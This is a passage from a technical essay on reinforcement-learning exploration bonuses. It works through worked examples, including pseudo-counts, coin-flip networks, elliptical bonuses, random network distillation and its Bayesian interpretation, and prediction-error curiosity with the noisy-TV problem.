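The last condition is easy to break. A simple model might, at each step, move the probability of the observed state a fraction α of the way towards 1 and all other probabilities the same fraction towards 0. The pseudo-count of a state with probability ρ is then ρ(1 − α)/α. If the agent has taken a million steps and spent 1% of them in state x, the true count is 10,000. If α shrinks as 1/n, the pseudo-count is also about 10,000. If α shrinks as n^(−2/3), a case that Bellemare and colleagues discuss, it is about 100. If α stays at 0.001, it is about 10 and remains near 10 however long the agent continues. In all three cases the model has roughly the right probability for x and would rank states in roughly the right order, but only the first gives bonuses of the right size.

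Bellemare and colleagues tested their pseudo-counts in Freeway, an Atari game in which the player moves a chicken across a road. Their density model, CTS, predicts each pixel from neighbouring ones. The chicken alternated between waiting for 250,000 frames and moving up for 250,000. By the end, it had been at the start position about 140,000 times and at the top of the screen 1,285 times. The pseudo-count for the top was almost zero on the first arrival and always stayed below the one for the start. Both grew roughly in line with the real counts, but they were only a fraction of those counts. The ratio between the two pseudo-counts was also wrong, and no choice of the weight λ can correct that.

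Ostrovski and colleagues replaced CTS with PixelCNN, a neural network that models images pixel by pixel. PixelCNN trained most reliably with a constant learning rate, which breaks the 1/n condition. An update could also overshoot and lower the probability of the state it had just trained on. The team therefore used the prediction gain, PG = ln ρ′ − ln ρ, which gives a pseudo-count of approximately 1/(e^PG − 1). They set negative gains to zero and multiplied the rest by c/√n, with c = 0.1.

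This schedule was chosen because it gave the best exploration in hard games, and it need not reproduce real counts. Setting the gain to zero also makes the pseudo-count infinite and the bonus zero, even if the state is new and the network has overshot. Changing c by one to two orders of magnitude did not spoil the results. The bonus varies roughly with √c, so its size could change by a factor of about three to ten over that range. Success in these games is therefore weak evidence that the bonuses were calibrated.

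Some methods avoid density models. *#Exploration* (2016) groups states with a hash function and counts visits to each group, so the hash function determines which states share a count. *Count-Based Exploration with the Successor Representation* (2018) uses a learned prediction of which states the agent will visit later, and finds that the size of this prediction grows with the visit count.

### Counting with coin flips

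The Coin Flip Network, which Lobel and colleagues introduced, gets a count by training a neural network to predict random labels. Each time the agent visits a state, the method draws d labels, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and stores them with the image. The network learns to predict the labels from the image by minimising the squared error. Since the labels are random, the best prediction for each of the d labels is the average of the values drawn over the state's n visits. That average is +1 or −1 after one visit and tends towards zero as the visits add up.

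Call the average of one label over n visits z, and the individual values c₁ to cₙ. Then

z² = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢcⱼ

The n terms with i = j are all 1. The others are zero on average, because the labels are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. The expected value of z² is therefore n/n², or 1/n. With two visits, for example, z is +1, 0 or −1 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and its expected square is 1/2. The bonus is the square root of the average z² over the d labels, so it is approximately 1/√n.

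The estimate has some noise even if the network learns perfectly. The variance of z² is 2/n² − 2/n³, and averaging over d labels divides it by d. Lobel and colleagues used d = 20, so for a state with 100 visits, the estimate of 1/n is typically off by about 31% and the bonus by about 16%. This error is zero for a state visited once. They also prove that no other random labels with mean 0 and variance 1 give a less noisy estimate.

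Each stored visit keeps its own labels, so the network can train on the same data many times and in any order, which a density-based pseudo-count does not allow. However, a network tends to output something close to zero for an image unlike any it has trained on. Zero is also the correct output for a state visited a very large number of times, so the agent would get almost no bonus for the states it knows least about.

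Lobel and colleagues deal with this by adding a random prior function, scaled so that a new state starts with a pseudo-count of about 1. They also train the network more often on states that seem to have few visits. Without either addition, the bonuses were still accurate for states with more than five visits, but not for the newest ones. To check that the bonuses did not come from the prior alone, they replaced every label with zero. Some states with a single visit still got a large bonus, but states with more visits got almost none, so the bonus's gradual decline with visits depends on the random labels.

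In the accuracy test on images of a grid, the Coin Flip Network's bonuses were close to 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to a state. The bonuses from PixelCNN, the pseudo-count method, did not distinguish 1 visit from 25 and were also on the wrong scale. Random network distillation's bonuses followed the trend better than PixelCNN's, but they had far more scatter than the Coin Flip Network's and fell faster than 1/√N in frequently visited states.

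The policy that collects the data can affect how accurate a method appears, so Lobel and colleagues ran a second test in which every method learned from data collected by a random policy. They used images of Taxi, a task in which a taxi picks up and delivers a passenger. The policy reached about 900 different states on a 5 × 5 grid and about 6,500 on a 10 × 10 grid in 200,000 interactions. The Coin Flip Network was again the most accurate.

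These results are good evidence that the network can count visits when states repeat exactly, but they don't show what it does when no image ever repeats and there is no true count to check against. Both tests were short enough for all the visits to fit in the network's store of one million. The network counts only the visits in that store, so a familiar state can look new again after its records have been deleted. For the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, Lobel and colleagues used a store of 20 million. *Count Counts* (2025) and *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) apply the method to the reasoning of language models.

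### Counting features

A count also depends on what the agent treats as the same state. *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (Henaff, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from MiniHack, a set of dungeon tasks in which each observation includes a clock. The clock makes every observation in an episode unique, so the count is always 1 and the bonus never changes. A method that counted whole observations failed completely. Counting only the agent's position solved a multi-room task but failed on a task called Freeze, while counting only the game's text messages solved Freeze but failed on the multi-room task.

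Their alternative describes each state by a vector of features φ and computes the elliptical bonus

b = φᵀC⁻¹φ, where C = Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ + λI

The sum runs over the states visited so far, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small positive number that makes C invertible, not the weight of the bonus. Henaff and colleagues reset C at the start of each episode, but the formula works equally well over the agent's whole history.

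Suppose first that the features are one-hot, so each state has its own feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 in all others. Each visit to a state then adds 1 to that state's diagonal entry in C. After N visits, the entry is N + λ and the bonus b is 1/(N + λ), or about 1/N when λ is negligible. √b is then the usual 1/√N.

With other features, visits to one state also reduce the bonus for states that resemble it. Take two features, λ = 1, and nine visits to a state with φ = (1, 0). The diagonal entries of C are now 10 and 1. The bonus is 0.1 for the visited state and 1 for a state with φ = (0, 1). For a state with φ = (0.6, 0.8), it is 0.36/10 + 0.64/1, or about 0.68. The agent has visited neither of the last two states, but it has some experience relevant to the second. A table of counts cannot reflect this because all unvisited states have the same count and so the same bonus, as *Exploration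 in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out.

The elliptical bonus has an exact connection with epistemic uncertainty. Suppose that the expected reward is φᵀθ, where θ is an unknown vector of weights, and that the observed rewards have Gaussian noise of variance σ². If the prior for each weight is an independent Gaussian with variance v, the standard formula that Osband and colleagues give for the posterior of θ implies that the posterior variance of the expected reward is

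σ² φᵀ(Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ + (σ²/v)I)⁻¹φ

This is the elliptical bonus with λ = σ²/v, multiplied by the noise variance, so in this setting the bonus equals the epistemic term up to a constant factor.

Lobel and colleagues show that the expected squared output of a linear Coin Flip Network is also the elliptical bonus with λ = 0, which gives ordinary inverse counts when the features are one-hot. The network's random training labels act as pure noise with variance 1, so the bonus measures how much a model fitted to that noise varies at each state. This is a good measure of uncertainty about reward if the reward depends on the same features and is equally noisy at every state.

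### A hundred visits, two answers

Bellemare and colleagues make the general case for treating counts as a measure of uncertainty. In the tabular case, confidence intervals and posteriors both shrink as 1/√N, where N is the visit count. For a Bayesian mixture of density models, they prove that 1/√N̂, where N̂ is the pseudo-count, is at least as large as the information gained from one more observation. But that information is about which states tend to occur, not what reward they give or where their actions lead.

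Even in a tabular problem, an agent can be much more uncertain about one state than about another with the same count. Suppose that each visit to a state gives a reward of 1 with unknown probability p and 0 otherwise, with a uniform prior on p. After k ones in n visits, the posterior mean of p is m = (k + 1)/(n + 2) and the posterior variance is m(1 − m)/(n + 3). The table shows the results for two states, with β = 1 for the count-based bonus.

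| Rewards in 100 visits | Count-based bonus | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ones, 50 zeros | 0.1 | 0.049 |
| 100 ones | 0.1 | 0.010 |

The agent is about five times as uncertain about the first state, but the bonus is the same. If half the rewards continued to be ones, the agent would need about 2,650 visits to the first state to become as certain about it as it was about the second after 100. In the second state, the bonus also falls more slowly than the uncertainty. Another 300 ones would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.0025, a quarter of what it was, but would only halve the bonus. No choice of β can make the bonus match the agent's uncertainty in both states.

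The count doesn't reflect this because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of possible rewards, not how much the observed rewards varied. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an alternative based on Bernstein's inequality, which includes the observed variance. It gives tighter bounds and often better guarantees, and it can give different bonuses to two states with equal counts. A practical bonus could do the same, but it would need to track outcomes as well as visits.

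Many pseudo-count bonuses also leave out the action. Strehl and Littman count each state-action pair separately, but the bonuses in Bellemare et al. and Lobel et al. depend only on the state. If an agent has gone left at a junction 100 times and never right, the junction has a count of 100 and a small bonus, although the agent knows nothing about what happens if it goes right.

A count can also be too low, as it was for the nine unopened boxes whose contents the agent already knew. Suppose a red lamp always gives one fixed reward, a blue lamp gives another, and a room with both gives the sum. The agent knows this rule but not the two amounts. After one visit to a room with only the red lamp and one to a room with only the blue lamp, it knows the exact reward for a room with both. Yet the count for that room is zero, so it would get the largest bonus.

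Features help here. After 50 visits to each of the single-lamp rooms, the elliptical bonus with λ = 1 is 2/51, or about 0.04, for the room with both lamps. A state with its own one-hot feature would get about the same bonus after 25 visits. The bonus stays above zero because the formula assumes noisy rewards.

Choosing the features is harder. Osband and colleagues object that a density model does not learn from the task how to generalise between states. Martin, Narayanan and colleagues (2017) try to address this in *Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* by computing pseudo-counts from the features that the agent uses to estimate value. In their example, the agent has seen the features (0, 1, 0) three times. The unseen combinations (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) then have probabilities of about 0.1 and about 0.002. With β = 1, the pseudo-count formula gives them bonuses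 of about 1.4 and 3.6, so the state that has less in common with past experience gets the larger bonus.

However, their density model treats the features as independent. After the 50 visits to each single-lamp room, it gives a pseudo-count of about 38 to both of those rooms and to the room with both lamps, which the agent has never entered. That is reasonable if the reward for both lamps is the sum of the rewards for each. But if the two lamps together opened a vault with unknown contents, the agent would have no idea what the room was worth, yet both this bonus and the elliptical one would still be small. The plain count of zero would then be the better guide.

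## What does the error of random network distillation measure?

Random network distillation (RND) gives the agent a prediction task unrelated to the environment's rewards and uses the prediction error as the bonus. It doesn't require a density model, as pseudo-counts do, or a good set of features, as elliptical bonuses do.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, build the task from two neural networks that receive the same observation x. The first, called the target, has random weights that never change. The second, the predictor, starts with different random weights, and the agent trains it to give the same output as the target on the observations it has met. The bonus is

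b(x) = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

where f(x) is the target's output, a list of numbers, and f̂(x) is the predictor's. A network usually predicts better on inputs that resemble its training data, so a large error suggests that x is unlike anything the agent has seen.

### One round of training

In the Atari games that Burda and colleagues used as tests, the method works as follows:

1. An agent acting at random takes a small number of steps, which give a first estimate of the mean and standard deviation of each part of the image.
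2. The learning agent plays 128 steps in each of 128 parallel copies of the game. It rescales each new image with those means and standard deviations, cuts off values beyond ±5, and computes the error.
3. It divides the errors by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the bonus returns, and combines them with the game's own rewards.
4. It updates its policy and value estimates, trains the predictor on the same observations, and plays the next 128 steps.

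The target cannot adapt to its inputs, so without the rescaling in the second step, its output might hardly change from one image to another. The division in the third step keeps bonuses on a similar scale across games, but it also removes any absolute meaning the size of the error had.

Burda and colleagues tested whether the error reflects novelty using MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, keeping the total number of images fixed. The error on new images of the other digit fell as the mixture contained more examples of it. This test varied how many different examples the predictor saw, which differs from how often an agent returns to one state.

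"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" also plots the bonus over one episode of Montezuma's Revenge. The bonus spiked when the agent lost a life, narrowly escaped an enemy or picked up an object. There was a large spike when the agent first reached a torch and smaller ones at rare events it had already met several times, so in that episode at least, the bonus ranked events sensibly by how new they were to the agent.

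Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too few similar examples, randomness in the quantity to predict, a network that lacks the information or capacity to predict it, and training that fails to find the best predictor. A fixed target removes the randomness, and a predictor with the target's architecture has enough capacity to copy it. The error then depends on the amount of data and the training process, but a bonus should measure only the amount of data.

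### Two inputs and a thousand visits

A linear example separates these two remaining causes. Suppose each observation is a pair of numbers and both networks are linear with a single output. The target's weights are (0.5, −1.2), and the predictor's initial weights are (−0.3, 0.4). They differ by (−0.8, 1.6), so the squared error is 0.64 at (1, 0) and 2.56 at (0, 1). The second input gets four times the bonus of the first, although the agent has visited neither.

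The agent now visits (1, 0) and trains the predictor until the error there is zero. The second weight has no effect on the output at (1, 0), so gradient descent moves the first weight to 0.5 and leaves the second at 0.4. The error at (0, 1) is still 2.56. Another thousand visits to (1, 0) would not change either error.

This also answers an objection that Burda and colleagues consider, that a good enough training method might make the predictor copy the target perfectly everywhere and leave no bonus. A predictor with the target's exact weights would do that, but gradient descent on (1, 0) cannot find the second weight.

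A fully trained RND therefore measures which kinds of input the data cover, not how often the agent has seen them. A bonus of zero at (1, 0) is correct if one visit reveals the reward there, but not if the reward is noisy. If the prior and noise variances are both 1, the posterior variance of the expected reward at (1, 0) is 1/(n + 1) after n visits, which is 0.5 after one visit and about 0.01 after 100. The error of a fully trained RND is zero in both cases.

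In practice, RND bonuses decline gradually with visits because the agent trains the predictor only a little at a time. If each visit to (1, 0) leads to one gradient step on half the squared error, with learning rate η, then each visit multiplies the squared error there by (1 − η)². The table compares the remaining share of the squared error with 1/n.

| Visits | 1/n | Share of error left, η = 0.1 | Share of error left, η = 0.01 |
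|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0000000007 | 0.13 |

Neither column follows 1/n. With the higher rate, the bonus happens to be about right after ten visits but is almost zero after 100. A real network learns different features at different speeds, so its error is a mixture of many such declines. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes RND's rate of decline as not well defined, because it depends on how the network learns. An exponential decline would also explain why Lobel and colleagues saw RND bonuses fall faster than 1/√N in states the agent visited often.

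The experimenter can set how quickly the bonus fades without changing what the agent has seen. Burda and colleagues began with 32 parallel copies of each game. When they moved to 128, they trained the predictor on a random quarter of the observations so that the bonus would not fade faster. With 1,024 copies, they used one observation in 32. The same visit therefore reduced the bonus by a different amount in each set-up, although the agent could learn just as much about the game from it.

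### A lower bound on the error

*Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks* (Ciosek, Fortuin and colleagues, 2020) gives the error a more precise meaning. It shows that uncertainty estimates obtained by fitting networks to random functions drawn from a prior never fall below the posterior uncertainty of a hypothetical Bayesian algorithm.

Suppose that the target is a random draw from the Bayesian's prior, and that the predictor learns the target's values at the training inputs. The predictor's expected squared error at any new input is then at least the posterior variance. This is because the posterior mean is the guess with the smallest expected squared error, and that error equals the posterior variance.

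Overestimating uncertainty is the safer error for an optimistic agent. A huge constant bonus would also satisfy the bound, but Ciosek and colleagues show that their estimates converge to zero as data accumulate.

The argument has two limits. First, it holds on average over many random targets, so the error for a single target can be small by chance. In the linear example before training, the error at (2, 1) is zero because the differences of −0.8 and 1.6 cancel. The agent would get no bonus for reaching that input, even though it has never been near it. Networks with many outputs reduce this risk by averaging over many random functions.

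Second, the Bayesian has to learn from the same kind of data as the predictor. RND's target is deterministic, so the argument does not cover a Bayesian who observes noisy rewards. After one visit to (1, 0), that Bayesian's posterior variance is 0.5, which is higher than the fully trained predictor's error.

Ciosek and colleagues found that random priors outperformed deep ensembles on calibration and on detecting unfamiliar inputs in computer vision. These tasks use a fixed training set, whereas an exploring agent keeps adding to its data.

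### Very wide networks

*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves an equality instead of a bound. The equality holds in the limit of infinitely wide networks, trained on a fixed dataset until their error on it is zero.

In this limit, each weight moves so little during training that the network behaves like a linear model. A function called the neural tangent kernel, Θ(x, x′), gives the effect of a training step at x′ on the output at x. It is the dot product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights at the two inputs, and it stays constant throughout training. Let ε₀ be the predictor's initial output minus the target's. After training on a set of inputs X, the error at x is

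ε(x) = ε₀(x) − Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ ε₀(X)

The second term is the part of the initial error at x that can be predicted, using the kernel, from the initial errors at the training inputs. Training removes that part and leaves the rest. In the linear example, Θ(x, x′) is the dot product of x and x′, so training on (1, 0) changes the error from −0.8x₁ + 1.6x₂ to 1.6x₂, as before.

A member of an ensemble starts from a random function f₀ and trains on real labels Y. It ends at

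f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (Y − f₀(X))

The labels shift every member's prediction by the same amount, so they don't affect the variance among members. The members differ only in the term f₀(x) − Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ f₀(X). This is the formula for RND's error with f₀ in place of ε₀. Since ε₀ is the difference between two independent random networks, its variance is twice that of f₀. RND's expected squared error is therefore twice the ensemble variance.

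In the full theorem, RND has K outputs, and half of the mean squared error over them has the same distribution as the sample variance of K + 1 separately trained networks. One corollary in the paper omits the factor of one half, although its proof includes it. The factor doesn't affect how RND ranks states, but it is needed to use the error as a variance.

In the limit of infinite width, the error of random network distillation (RND) and the variance of a finite ensemble both equal the variance of an infinite ensemble multiplied by χ²(K)/K, where χ²(K) is a chi-squared random variable with K degrees of freedom. K is the number of outputs for RND and one less than the number of networks for an ensemble. The typical relative error is √(2/K), which is about 63% for an ensemble of six networks and about 6% for RND with 512 outputs. One RND model with 512 outputs is therefore as precise as an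 ensemble of 513 networks. The outputs share their hidden layers, so they are statistically independent only at infinite width.

### From ensemble variance to a posterior

An ensemble's variance is not generally a Bayesian posterior variance. In Bayesian inference, a single covariance function determines both how much the functions vary before any data is seen and how data at one input changes predictions at another. In an ensemble, the initial functions have covariance κ, but training generalises between inputs according to a different function, Θ.

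Suppose that the initial outputs at a training input x₁ and a new input x each have variance 1 and have covariance 0.6, and that Θ is 2 at each input and 0.8 between them. Training subtracts 0.8/2 = 0.4 times the initial output at x₁ from the initial output at x, which leaves a variance of 1 + 0.16 − 0.48 = 0.68. Bayesian inference with the same initial distribution over functions would subtract 0.6 times the initial output at x₁, which leaves a posterior variance of 0.64. The ensemble's variance is slightly too high, as the bound predicts.

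Zanger and colleagues remove the mismatch by changing RND's target. They split Θ into a part from the last layer, which equals κ, and a part from all earlier layers. Their new target is a random linear function of the predictor's initial gradients in the earlier layers, so its covariance equals the second part. The initial error's covariance is then the sum of the two parts, which is Θ. After training, the error's variance exactly equals the posterior variance of a Bayesian whose prior covariance is Θ, so it doesn't need to be halved. In the example, the prior variance is 2 and the posterior variance is 2 − 0.8²/2 = 1.68.

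With this target, the error before squaring is a random draw from the posterior recentred on zero. Adding it to an estimate of the posterior mean gives the kind of sample Thompson sampling needs. The Bayesian result requires the changed target, which the RND that Burda and colleagues introduced does not use.

To check the theory, Zanger and colleagues trained two-layer networks on ten random points in three dimensions and tested them on 5,000 others. They compared an ensemble of 512 networks with one RND model with 512 outputs, and made the same comparison for the Bayesian versions. In both cases, as the networks became wider, the gap between RND's errors and the ensemble's variances shrank sharply, including at widths people use in practice, and the two became more closely correlated.

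This supports the derivation, but the task was tiny and the dataset fixed. Zanger and colleagues leave open how well the equivalence holds at finite width, where networks learn new features during training, or when the data keep changing, as they do in reinforcement learning. Their proofs also assume training on the full dataset in very small steps.

The theorem's assumption of complete training matters just as much, because it makes the error zero at every input in the training data, whether the agent has met that input once or a thousand times. The theorem therefore gives the error a meaning only at new inputs. When a practical agent keeps revisiting a state, the bonus it receives there comes from incomplete training, which the theorem doesn't cover.

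RND's error is also independent of the rewards, so, like a visit count, it cannot reflect how much the rewards at a state vary. The same is true of the variance of an ensemble of infinitely wide networks, which does not depend on the labels. An ensemble of finite-width networks might reflect this variation, because the networks can learn features from the labels, but the theorem does not cover that case.

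### Uneven before training, mismatched after it

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation*, measured the errors of small networks and found what they call bonus inconsistency. They argue that every state should have the same bonus before training, because the agent knows nothing about any of them. After training, they want the bonus to be proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to the state.

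The test used points in a square as states and drew 100 random distributions of visits. It treated the bonuses as shares of a total and computed their KL divergence from the desired shares, which is zero for a perfect match.

| Comparison | RND | Distributional RND |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, with equal bonuses | 0.0377 | 0.0070 |
| After training, with 1/√n | 0.0946 | 0.0476 |

If two equally large groups of states should all have the same bonus, a divergence of 0.0377 means that one group gets about 1.75 times the bonus of the other, and 0.0070 means about 1.27 times. The divergences after training correspond to ratios of about 2.5 for RND and 1.9 for the variant. With both methods, the divergence after training varied by about 0.04 between sets of visits, so the variant is better on average but may not be better in every case. The test uses shares, so it doesn't measure whether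 the bonuses are the right size overall.

These results do not contradict the theorem about wide networks. Yang and colleagues used networks with only 16 units per hidden layer and 16 outputs, and their predictor had one more layer than the target. With 16 outputs, chance alone would make a typical bonus differ from its expected value by about 35% (√(2/16) ≈ 0.35), even if the hidden layers were infinitely wide. That could account for much of the unevenness before training. In Atari games, where they used 512 outputs, the same formula gives about 6%.

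More outputs do not remove the problem entirely. Fang and colleagues used RND with 256 outputs and tracked the bonus at five states as visits accumulated. The bonuses still differed markedly between states after the same number of visits, as one would expect if the predictor learns some inputs faster than others.

### Adding noise to the target

Distributional RND, Yang and colleagues' variant, replaces the single target with N fixed random networks, ten in most of their experiments. Each time the agent meets a state, it picks one of these networks at random and uses that network's output as the label. As in the Coin Flip Network, the best prediction after n visits is the average of the n labels.

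For a single output, let μ be the mean of the N targets at that state and s² their variance. The best prediction f* then satisfies

E[(f* − μ)²] = s²/n

The error now depends on the number of visits even if training is complete. Yang and colleagues show that the Coin Flip Network's bonus is a special case of theirs. Ordinary RND is another special case, with one target and only the first of the two terms below.

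The full bonus is

b = α‖f̂ − μ‖² + (1 − α)√((f̂² − μ²)/s²)

with α = 0.9 in most of the experiments. The first term is the squared distance from the mean target. The ratio under the root has an expected value of 1/n when the predictor is fully trained, so the second term estimates 1/√n. The two terms start at about the same size, but by the end of training the first is about a hundred times smaller, so a fixed α is enough to shift the weight to the second.

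Yang and colleagues also tested the two terms separately. Before training, the first term was more even than the second (0.0070 against 0.0104). After training, the second term was closer to 1/√n, with a divergence of 0.0396 against 0.0703 for the first. This fits the roles they intended for the terms, since the improvement after training came mostly from the second, which estimates a count.

Their mathematical argument for the first term is weaker. For linear networks with independent weights of variance σ² and mean zero, the expected first term before training is

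(1 + 1/N) σ²‖x‖²

Yang and colleagues point out that a larger N reduces the difference between the bonuses of two states. But it reduces the bonuses themselves by the same proportion. An input twice as long as another has four times the expected bonus for every N. Extra targets can reduce unevenness due to chance but, in this model, not unevenness due to input length.

The second term is right on average but can be very noisy. Suppose a state has two targets, with outputs 1 and 3, so that μ = 2 and s² = 1. After one visit, the best prediction is 1 or 3, so the ratio (f̂² − μ²)/s² is −3 or 5. Its average is 1, which is correct for n = 1, but neither value is close to 1, and −3 has no real square root. Averaging over many outputs makes such values less likely.

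Fang and colleagues instead use the ratio (f̂ − μ)²/s², which equals 1 for either prediction in this example. Their method, random distribution distillation, uses one fixed random network to give the mean μ and draws each label from a Gaussian with that mean and a fixed variance σ². The bonus is the squared distance between the prediction and μ, averaged over the outputs. For a fully trained predictor, its expected value is σ²/n. With 256 outputs, the bonus typically differs from that value by about 9%. As σ approaches zero, the labels stop varying and the method becomes ordinary RND.

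This still assumes a fully trained predictor. Fang and colleagues split their bonus into a part that follows the visit count and a part that reflects how far the predictor is from its optimum. New states are a separate difficulty because they have no labels to average. The method worked best with both μ and σ set to 1. An untrained predictor outputs values near zero, so a new state's bonus starts close to 1, which is also the expected bonus after one visit. The method therefore does little to distinguish a state the agent has never visited from one it has visited once.

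The noise in the labels stands in for noise in the rewards, as it does in the Coin Flip Network. To match the agent's uncertainty about reward, the label noise at each state would have to be as large as the reward noise there, and neither method does this. Fang and colleagues tried a variance that differed from state to state, but they took it from a random network rather than from the rewards, and it worked less well than σ = 1.

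### Penalising unfamiliar actions

RND's error can also serve as a penalty. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed dataset, so if it overestimates the value of an action missing from the data, it cannot try the action and correct the estimate. One remedy is to compute the error from the state and action together and subtract λb from the action's value, so that the policy stays close to actions in the dataset.

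Rezaeifar and colleagues (2022) found that RND's errors did not separate familiar actions from unfamiliar ones well enough to make a useful penalty. Nikulin and colleagues (2023) concluded instead that RND could distinguish familiar from unfamiliar actions, but that the way the network combined the action with the state made it hard for the policy to find actions with a low penalty.

An exploring agent needs only the size of the bonus at the states it reaches, but an offline agent with continuous actions, such as forces on a robot's joints, adjusts each action by following the slope of the penalty. Even if the penalty is larger for every unfamiliar action than for every familiar one, its slope may not lead the agent back to actions in the data.

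Nikulin and colleagues replaced concatenation of the state and action with feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM), in which one input sets a scale and a shift for the hidden units that process the other. Yang and colleagues used FiLM in their offline agent and added a first layer that multiplies features of the state by features of the action.

The scores that Yang and colleagues report support Nikulin's side of the dispute. They are scaled so that 100 is roughly expert performance. On 18 datasets of simulated robots that run or hop, soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, averaged 16.2 without a penalty and 82.6 with the RND penalty. On six maze datasets, the averages were 0 and 60.9. A signal that could not recognise unfamiliar actions would probably not make so much difference. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of FiLM, because it includes no version of RND without FiLM.

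Distributional RND averaged 86.0 on the robots and 76.0 on the mazes. The gain was largest in one medium-sized maze, where the score rose from 38.5 to 86.2 and varied much less between runs. Yang and colleagues took the RND scores from another paper instead of rerunning it, so differences in tuning may explain some of the gap.

The tuning also suggests that the size of this penalty means little by itself, even though the signal was designed to follow visit counts. Yang and colleagues tuned the penalty's weight, λ, separately for each dataset. For the policy update, λ ranged from 0.05 to 15 across the robot datasets. Different reward scales could explain some of that range, but λ still varied a hundredfold, from 0.05 to 5, across the datasets for a single robot, the halfcheetah, where the task was the same.

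## Why does prediction error mistake noise for ignorance?

RND's predictor copies a fixed function, so its task contains no randomness. An older kind of bonus comes from predicting the environment itself. *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (Schmidhuber, 1991) gave the agent a model that predicts what happens next, and a bonus proportional to the model's error. Unlike state counts and RND, such a bonus can reflect where actions lead. But where the environment is random, as with the roll of a die, the error never goes away.

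### Features learned by predicting actions

*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The agent cannot predict the position of each leaf, so a bonus based on pixel prediction error stays high, even though the leaves don't affect the agent. Pathak and colleagues wanted the agent to predict only what it can control or what can affect it.

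Their curiosity module has three parts:

- An encoder turns each image s into a list of 288 numbers, φ(s), called features.
- An inverse model receives the features of two successive images and predicts which action the agent took between them.
- A forward model receives the current features and the action, and predicts the next features.

The bonus is proportional to the forward model's squared error, ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖², where s′ is the next image, φ(s′) is the encoder's features for that image, and φ̂(s′) is the forward model's prediction of them. The motion of the leaves doesn't help predict the agent's action, so the encoder isn't trained to include it in the features.

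Pathak and colleagues tested this in a 3D maze with a single reward at least 270 steps from the start. They replaced 40% of every image with white noise. The agent with learned features still achieved a perfect score. An agent that predicted raw pixels solved the maze without the noise but struggled when the noise was added.

The noise in this test did not depend on the agent's actions, but suppose one action switches a television to a random channel. The encoder processes each image separately, so the inverse model can detect a change of channel only if the features contain information about what is on the screen. The forward model then has to predict a random picture. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that the features may also omit important things that the agent cannot immediately affect. The agent would get no bonus for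 learning about those.

### Three sources of one error

Let y be one pixel of the next image and m its average value, given the current state and action. Let f be the model's forecast after training on one random dataset, and f̄ the average forecast over many such datasets. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, use a standard split of the expected squared error, which in this notation is

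E[(y − f)²] = E[(y − m)²] + (f̄ − m)² + E[(f − f̄)²]

The terms on the right are called noise, bias and variance. Noise is aleatoric, and variance is epistemic because it shrinks as the dataset grows. Bias is harder to classify because it can have two sources. Early in training, some of it comes from too little data, since the forecasts are still close to their starting values. The rest would remain even with unlimited data, because no model in this class can remove it. An exploring agent should look for error that more data would reduce, but it observes only the total error.

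Suppose a pixel is black (0) or white (1) at random, with equal probability, at every step. The best forecast is 0.5, and its squared error is always 0.25. If the agent forecasts the average of the n values it has seen, the expected squared error is 0.25 + 0.25/n. The epistemic part, 0.25/n, falls from half of the error after one observation to about 1% after 100, while the total falls only from 0.5 to 0.2525.

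Now suppose that a pixel is white when exactly one of two switches is on. The switches determine the pixel perfectly, but a linear model cannot represent the rule. If all four settings of the switches are equally common, the model's best forecast is 0.5 for each, and the error again stays at 0.25. An agent that has never seen a third pixel, which is always white, might also forecast 0.5 and have an error of 0.25, but this is the only one of the three pixels that should earn a bonus.

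The random pixel is worth much more to the agent than the unseen one. If the agent learns the unseen pixel after one look, it earns a bonus of 0.25 once. It earns 0.25 from the random pixel at every step, for a total of 0.25/(1 − 0.99) = 25 with a discount factor of 0.99. The problem remains if the bonus is instead the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the outcome. Even a perfect model then leaves an average bonus equal to the entropy of the outcome, which is ln 2, or about 0.69, for the random pixel.

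### The noisy television

Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment in which an agent finds a television showing static and never leaves. In a large-scale study, Burda and colleagues trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. Agents using features learned by predicting actions earned more game reward than random play in 75% of the Atari games. The team saw no sign of the noisy-TV problem in these games, so they built a test for it.

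The test used a 3D maze of nine rooms, with a reward only in the room farthest from the start. Agents without a bonus never found the reward, while agents with one usually learned to reach it every time. The team then added a television and an action that changed its channel. Agents with the bonus now learned far more slowly, whether they used features learned by predicting actions or features from a fixed random network, though some eventually reached the reward consistently.

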